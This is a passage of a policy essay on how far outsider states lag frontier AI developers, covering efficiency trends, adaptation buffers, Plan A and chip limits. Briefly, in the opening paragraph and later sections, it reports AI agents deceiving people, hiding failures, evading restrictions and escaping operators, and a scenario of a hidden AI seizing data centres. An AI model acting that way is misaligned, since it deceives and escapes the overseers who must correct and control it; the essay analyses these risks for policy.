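A careless outsider may also lose control of a less capable system than a careful leader would, because the capability a system needs to escape depends on how well its operator guards it. An outsider with poor security could therefore reach its danger threshold earlier than *T* + *L*. The Straits Times reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. There was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped from their operators, as American companies' agents had. The worst known incidents have involved the most capable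 agents, but these studies suggest that weaker systems have some of the same tendencies.

### Why the same chips do more each year

A state can eventually cross a threshold without buying more chips, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines this *algorithmic efficiency* with the falling price of computation to get a developer's return on each dollar it invests.

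Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of rising efficiency and falling prices. Suppose these together cut the cost of training a given model to a quarter each year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in four years, so many more states and companies could afford to train it. This is the *access effect*. By then, a developer still spending $1 billion would get what $256 billion buys today, which is the *performance effect*. Large investors would therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and everyone else would get it later. This is the reasoning behind *T* + *L*, and it explains how a leader can stay ahead while dangerous capabilities spread.

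A state's wait can be calculated from the rate of progress. If the frontier used *R* times as much compute to cross a threshold as the state can afford, and the compute needed falls by a factor of *a* every year, the state crosses it after

log(*R*) / log(*a*) years.

The table shows how long a state with a thousandth of the necessary compute would have to wait. The last column uses Mythos Preview's cyber ability in April 2026 as the threshold.

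| Efficiency gain per year | Years to make up a factor of 1,000 | Date for the Mythos Preview level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | mid-2032 |
| 6 times | 3.9 | early 2030 |
| 16 times | 2.5 | late 2028 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | end of 2027 |

The lowest rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which examined models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used test scores instead and estimated a fall of about sixfold a year.

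Both of the highest rates come from a forum post by Aaron Scher, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, he drew a trend line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute. The median trend was 16-fold a year. When he gave more weight to the levels he thought most informative, he got 60-fold a year. He called the work a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

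The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. How well a model predicts text reflects only the first stage of training, but test scores also reflect later stages, which have improved a lot since 2023. Training for popular tests may inflate the higher estimates, and so may distillation, because the compute used to train the large model isn't included in the small model's total.

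All four rates may be too optimistic for a very small program. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the gains of 2012 to 2023 in small experiments. They could account for less than a hundredfold improvement, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Most of the rest came from methods that help large models much more than small ones. A hundredfold improvement in 11 years is about 1.5 times a year, and a state limited to that rate would need more than 16 years to make up a factor of 1,000.

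The rate therefore depends on what the state can copy. A wait of two and a half to four years seems plausible for a state that can study open-weight models and train on their answers, and six years or more for one that can't use them. A state that can also buy newer chips each year would get there sooner. If a dollar buys a third more computation each year, the threefold rate becomes fourfold, and the wait falls from 6.3 years to about five.

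The earlier formula put such a state only 32 months behind because it assumed that the state's compute grows as fast as the leader's. If the state's compute stays fixed, the lag grows. When the frontier's compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the state's lag at a threshold is about 15 months longer for each year later that the frontier crosses it. So a joint project shouldn't measure a small outsider's lag once and apply it to every later danger. The state may reach the first thresholds fairly soon after the frontier but take much longer to reach later ones.

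### Whether small programs eventually catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that small developers will approach the performance of the largest ones, even if the largest keep increasing their spending faster, because extra compute brings less and less improvement.

The argument relies on *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss can't fall below a certain minimum, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The loss above that minimum, called avoidable loss here, is roughly proportional to compute raised to a small negative power. With a power of −0.15, which is close to published estimates, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute has about 2.8 times as much avoidable loss.

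If the leader's avoidable loss is 0.10, the follower's is 0.28, a difference of 0.18. If both then get a thousand times as much effective compute, the leader's avoidable loss falls to about 0.035 and the follower's to 0.10. The difference shrinks to about 0.065, although the leader still has a thousand times as much compute as the follower. As both continue to gain compute, the difference approaches zero.

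This argument is convincing about loss but much less so about danger. A small difference in loss can separate a model that makes a serious mistake once in a hundred steps from one that does so once in fifty. The first would complete a 32-step attack without a serious mistake about 72 percent of the time, and the second about 52 percent. Much recent progress has also come from reinforcement learning, which the theory doesn't cover. Gundlach and colleagues use test results to argue that loss is a good guide to ability, but the Chinese lag has remained at several months despite years of progress.

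A smaller difference in loss doesn't necessarily mean a shorter lag. In the example, the follower reaches the leader's original level only after the whole thousandfold improvement. The theory would therefore weaken the relative worry, because being first would bring less advantage. It would leave the absolute worry unchanged, or make it worse if many small developers ended up close to the most dangerous systems.

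### What an outsider needs besides the model

One objection is that having a dangerous model isn't enough to do great harm. An attacker also needs computers to run it, people who know how to use it and, for some purposes, materials. A state with few chips might have a model that crosses a danger threshold and still be able to do very little with it.

Computing needs aren't much of an obstacle to cyberattacks. AISI estimates that one attempt at its 32-step range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for two older closed models. If an hour on an H100 chip is worth $2, the sanctioned state with 1,100 H100s could run about 1,100 attempts a day. If a model with Kimi K3's success rate cost the same to run, more than 100 of those daily attempts would succeed against networks as weak as the range.

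Real attacks would fail more often. Attackers first have to get into each network, and failed attempts alert the defenders. They also need a way to profit from what they steal, or some other use for it. But a state with an intelligence service already has people who do this work. Low reliability is also less of a problem for an attacker with thousands of possible targets than for a company that needs its software to work every time.

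Materials and practical skill are much more serious obstacles in biology. A shortage of chips gives almost no protection, because a model needs very little computing power to answer questions, but the model can't supply a laboratory or practical skill. The trial suggests that these obstacles still stopped nearly all novices in 2025. They protect less against a state with its own laboratories.

Gaining a military advantage over the members would take far more computing power, because a state would have to run AI throughout its armed forces and weapons research for years, against opponents doing the same with better models and more chips. Automating AI research also takes a lot of chips. The objection is therefore strongest for the harms that a lead already reduces.

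A state also doesn't have to train a dangerous model if another program publishes one. How soon every state can get a capability depends on the shortest lag among the programs that publish their models. At the end of 2026, these programs are mainly run by Chinese companies and are about four to seven months behind in cyberattacks. In future, a friendly mid-sized state with a good open-weight program could determine the timing, even if it meant no harm. The sanctioned state's own lag of several years would matter only if all of these developers stopped publishing their best models and nobody stole one.

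## Whether a dangerous program far behind is a reason to go faster

The members of a joint project can feel short of time even when they don't fear being overtaken. If a state two years behind will eventually have a model that can break into hospital networks, the members will want those networks repaired before it arrives. Some may conclude that the project should build its own next model sooner, to find the weaknesses first. This pressure comes from what the other state's model will be able to do, so a longer lead doesn't remove it the way it removes race pressure.

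### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, the buffer is currently about four to seven months, because the best open-weight models are that far behind the frontier.

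Toner was responding to a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She thinks these controls can't last, because any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

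She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer, neither of which requires anyone to build faster. Developers can delay a capability's spread, for example by keeping their strongest models closed for longer. Forecasters can predict a capability earlier, so that preparation starts before any model has it.

Bernardi and co-authors make a broader case for preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They want governments to complement limits on AI capabilities with measures that avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. For example, a hospital can keep offline backups, which doesn't require a frontier model.

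### What a stronger model gives defenders

The argument for speed is that some defensive work does need a frontier model. Claude Mythos Preview is the best example. According to the AI Prophecy Index, a website that checks AI predictions, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems during testing. It also built a complete attack on a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The site's assessments are AI-assisted and it advises readers to check the underlying sources, so the count is only a rough guide.

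Anthropic responded in April 2026 by restricting the model to a defensive project instead of releasing it to everyone. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that nearly matched it at building attacks, came out in August. Defenders with access therefore had about a four-month head start, and would have had none if Anthropic had waited until August to build the model.

But finding a flaw doesn't repair it. Suppose a model finds 4,000 serious flaws at once, the people who maintain the software can repair 600 a month, and attackers get a similar model four months later. By then, 1,600 flaws are still open. Having the model a month sooner would allow 600 more repairs, while doubling the repair staff would allow all 4,000 to be fixed in the original four months. A stronger model adds little once there are more known flaws than people can fix.

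When the outside program is far behind, the project also has a long buffer without going any faster. Toner accepts that defenders can sometimes use a stronger model to protect against a weaker one, but she considers this only part of the answer.

Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed in Perry World House's collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She argues that much of the danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how far the technology has got, so acceleration could make the world more stable by shortening that period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that rapid development already makes companies cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or war. Kreps's argument fits powers that might plausibly build AGI first, but it is much weaker for a state years behind, because that state's hidden program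 would be just as hard to see after the project had finished.

### How the frontier's speed moves the outsider's date

Going faster can also bring the danger closer, because an outsider that copies the leader speeds up too.

Let *k* be the share of the outsider's progress that depends on the leader. If the leader reaches a threshold *d* months late, the outsider reaches it *kd* months late. A six-month delay by the leader therefore delays the outsider by six months if all of its progress depends on the leader, three months if half does, and not at all if none does.

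Suppose the frontier would normally cross some threshold in January 2028, and the outsider in January 2030. The buffer is then 24 months.

| Outsider's dependence | Outsider's date if the frontier is six months late | Buffer | Outsider's date if the frontier is six months early | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | July 2030 | 24 months | July 2029 | 24 months |
| Half | April 2030 | 21 months | October 2029 | 27 months |
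| None | January 2030 | 18 months | January 2030 | 30 months |

If the outsider depends fully on the leader's work, going faster doesn't help the defenders, because the buffer stays the same length and the danger arrives six months sooner. If the outsider is independent, its date doesn't change, so each month the leader gains adds a month to the buffer. The argument for speed is therefore strongest against a secret program that learns nothing from the leader and weakest against one that mostly copies.

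China is somewhere in between. If about 58 percent of Chinese progress comes from the developers' own work, as in the earlier example, *k* is about 0.42. A six-month delay at the frontier would then delay China by about two and a half months. A state that only adapts Chinese open-weight models would be delayed about as long. Nobody has measured *k* for a sanctioned state that trains its own models, but it would be above zero if the state used published methods.

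The same reasoning shows how long a project can slow down without leaving defenders too little time. If the buffer is normally *L* months and the defences take *D* months to prepare, then

longest safe delay = (*L* − *D*) / (1 − *k*).

With a 24-month buffer and defences that take 12 months, the project can wait 12 months if the outsider is independent and 24 months if it is half dependent. If the outsider is fully dependent, this worry doesn't limit how long the project can wait. So a distant outsider creates a deadline for some thresholds, but it usually leaves the project plenty of time.

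A close outsider is harder to handle. If it is seven months behind and the defences take 12 months, the defenders need five more months. At *k* = 0.42, the project would have to reach the threshold nearly nine months sooner to gain those five months, and the outsider would also get there about three and a half months sooner. The world would have less time before either program had a dangerous system.

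Restricting access is usually a better way to gain time than delaying release, because it holds copiers back just as much without delaying defenders. If the project builds the model on schedule but gives only defenders access for the first six months, an outsider that depends entirely on copying the model falls six months further behind. The restriction gains no time against an independent outsider. It also fails if someone steals the model, or if so many organisations have access that its outputs leak.

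### Repairing software and preparing for a pathogen

A software company can write a patch in days and send it to millions of computers over the internet, but getting everyone to install it takes longer. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. Some hospital computers still did not have it almost two months later, on 12 May, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw and disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England.

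Toner's suggestions for cyber defence are aimed partly at this problem. She proposes a large effort to help the companies that run critical infrastructure change their security practices, new defensive tools built with the best models, and plans for recovering from a major attack.

Biological defences take much longer to deploy. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. US regulators authorised the vaccine that December, and most of the world's population had to wait until at least 2021 for any vaccine. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of that time, so a model that designed vaccines instantly would have saved two days.

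Many useful preparations don't depend on a new model. Toner's list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring outbreaks more widely and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She thought the danger from models that help novices make known pathogens was already clear enough for governments to begin.

Software defenders need a long buffer between the frontier model and the outsider's, because much of their work starts when the frontier model arrives. Biological defenders can start today, so they need the outsider's model to arrive as late as possible. Suppose a biological defence program starts in January 2027 and takes 39 months. Against the half-dependent outsider in the table, it would finish three months too late if the frontier stayed on schedule. It would finish just in time if the frontier slowed by six months, and six months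 late if the frontier sped up by six months.

In that example, slowing down leaves a buffer of 21 months for software repairs. Unless repairs take longer than that and can't start with existing models, a project that cares about both dangers would do better to slow down and spend the time on vaccines, stockpiles and hospital computers.

### Plan A and programs outside it

The most detailed published plan for slowing down together gives outside programs serious attention, but mainly as rivals. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, describes Plan A's main provisions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

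The two governments would control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies would keep developing AI there under a capability ceiling that rises in step for both countries. Other countries would accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls this a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because he doubts that any other country could do much with AI on its own. Rodriguez and Cox report in a write-up of an interview about the plan that it would ultimately include every country with a major AI program or a part of the chip supply chain.

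The plan assumes that someone will cheat. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret program using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It gives such a program less than a 10 percent chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough. A reader of the project's blog objected that China could benefit even from a failed secret program, because the agreement would have slowed the United States.

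The earlier compute formula gives a much shorter lag. In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese program has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, 1/400 of the world's stock at the start of 2029. The formula would put it only 28 months behind. The difference probably comes from the plan's other rules. A hidden program can't easily buy new chips, while the inspected companies make most of their progress by adding more. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project reports "substantial uncertainty" about its estimates for secret programs.

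Fear of these programs is one reason the plan doesn't simply stop AI development. The AI Futures Project argued that a hidden program with 100,000 chips would gain little while everyone else kept advancing, but might gain a lot if everyone else had stopped for ten years. One critic replied that the advancing world would be easier to take over, because it would be full of data centres and robots that a hidden AI could seize, and that chips mostly wear out in about five years. The AI Futures Project conceded that the answer wasn't obvious. Even if its argument is right, it supports only enough progress to stay ahead of a small program, and a project with a lead of several years has already made that much progress.

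The plan's protection against dangerous programs that stay behind is less convincing. Companies would have to publish their algorithms, so a state outside the agreement could read them too. One commenter worried that new methods might make already-downloaded open-weight models dangerous. To limit this, the plan would keep the weights of frontier models closed. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's reasons, that secret programs could build on open weights and that terrorists could use them to design biological weapons. The plan also recommends substantial biological defences but strongly favours prevention, because attackers have such an advantage in biology.

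Toner would probably agree about keeping frontier weights closed for a while, but she differs on how long prevention can last. In her view, a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Plan A relies on the weights staying secret and on training methods improving slowly. Alexander admits that trustworthy agreements become impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, though he expects that to take decades under the plan.

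A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is stricter towards states that don't join. It would halt dangerous AI development instead of pooling it, but a joint project could borrow its rules for outsiders. Under *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, states must join to make and own AI chips without provoking other states. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor the work. If that proved too risky, members could ban non-members from renting chips or using models online. Belfield's proposed ban on chip exports to countries without certified regulation is similar, and it accompanies a joint project.

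### Admission, chip limits and defence

These plans combine measures that address different worries.

| Response | Worry about being overtaken | Worry about a dangerous program that stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting the outsider | Turns a rival into a partner, if inspections work | Puts its models under common safety rules |
| Limiting its chips | Slows it and preserves the lead | Delays training a dangerous model, but not downloading one |
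| Building defences | Little effect | Reduces harm from cyberattacks, and to a lesser extent from pathogens and escaped systems |

Admission is the only one of the three that directly addresses both worries. It should be easier with a state that is far behind, since the party falling behind has more reason to want a deal. The forum discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* makes this point about China and the United States. A friendly mid-sized state might join for access to better models and a share of the profits, unless it mainly wants independence. Admission would also give a possible future rival a closer look at the members' work, so they might let it use finished models but keep the weights and training methods to themselves.

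Chip limits are most useful against a program that needs a huge cluster, because chips scattered across many places are a poor substitute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised training run at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. If the danger threshold is fixed, the limits only delay a program from reaching it. If the compute needed falls three- to sixfold a year, cutting a state's chips by a factor of ten delays it by between 15 months and two years. Toner considers export controls useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, and eight chips can be enough to run a model that others have trained. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that nobody can detect the misuse of a capable model that runs on local hardware.

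Defence doesn't need the outsider's consent, and it works just as well if the members have misjudged the lag or if the attacker is a criminal group with a downloaded model. It is the most promising response left against a sanctioned state that refuses to join and already has few chips. It does much less to reduce China's chance of overtaking the project, which would require chip limits or an agreement.

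None of this deals well with an outsider that loses control of its own system. Toner is less hopeful about adaptation in that case, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Better network security would make it harder for escaped agents to spread, but the outsider's own precautions matter more. The project could share its methods for testing and containing AI agents even with a hostile state, provided those methods didn't also make the agents more capable.
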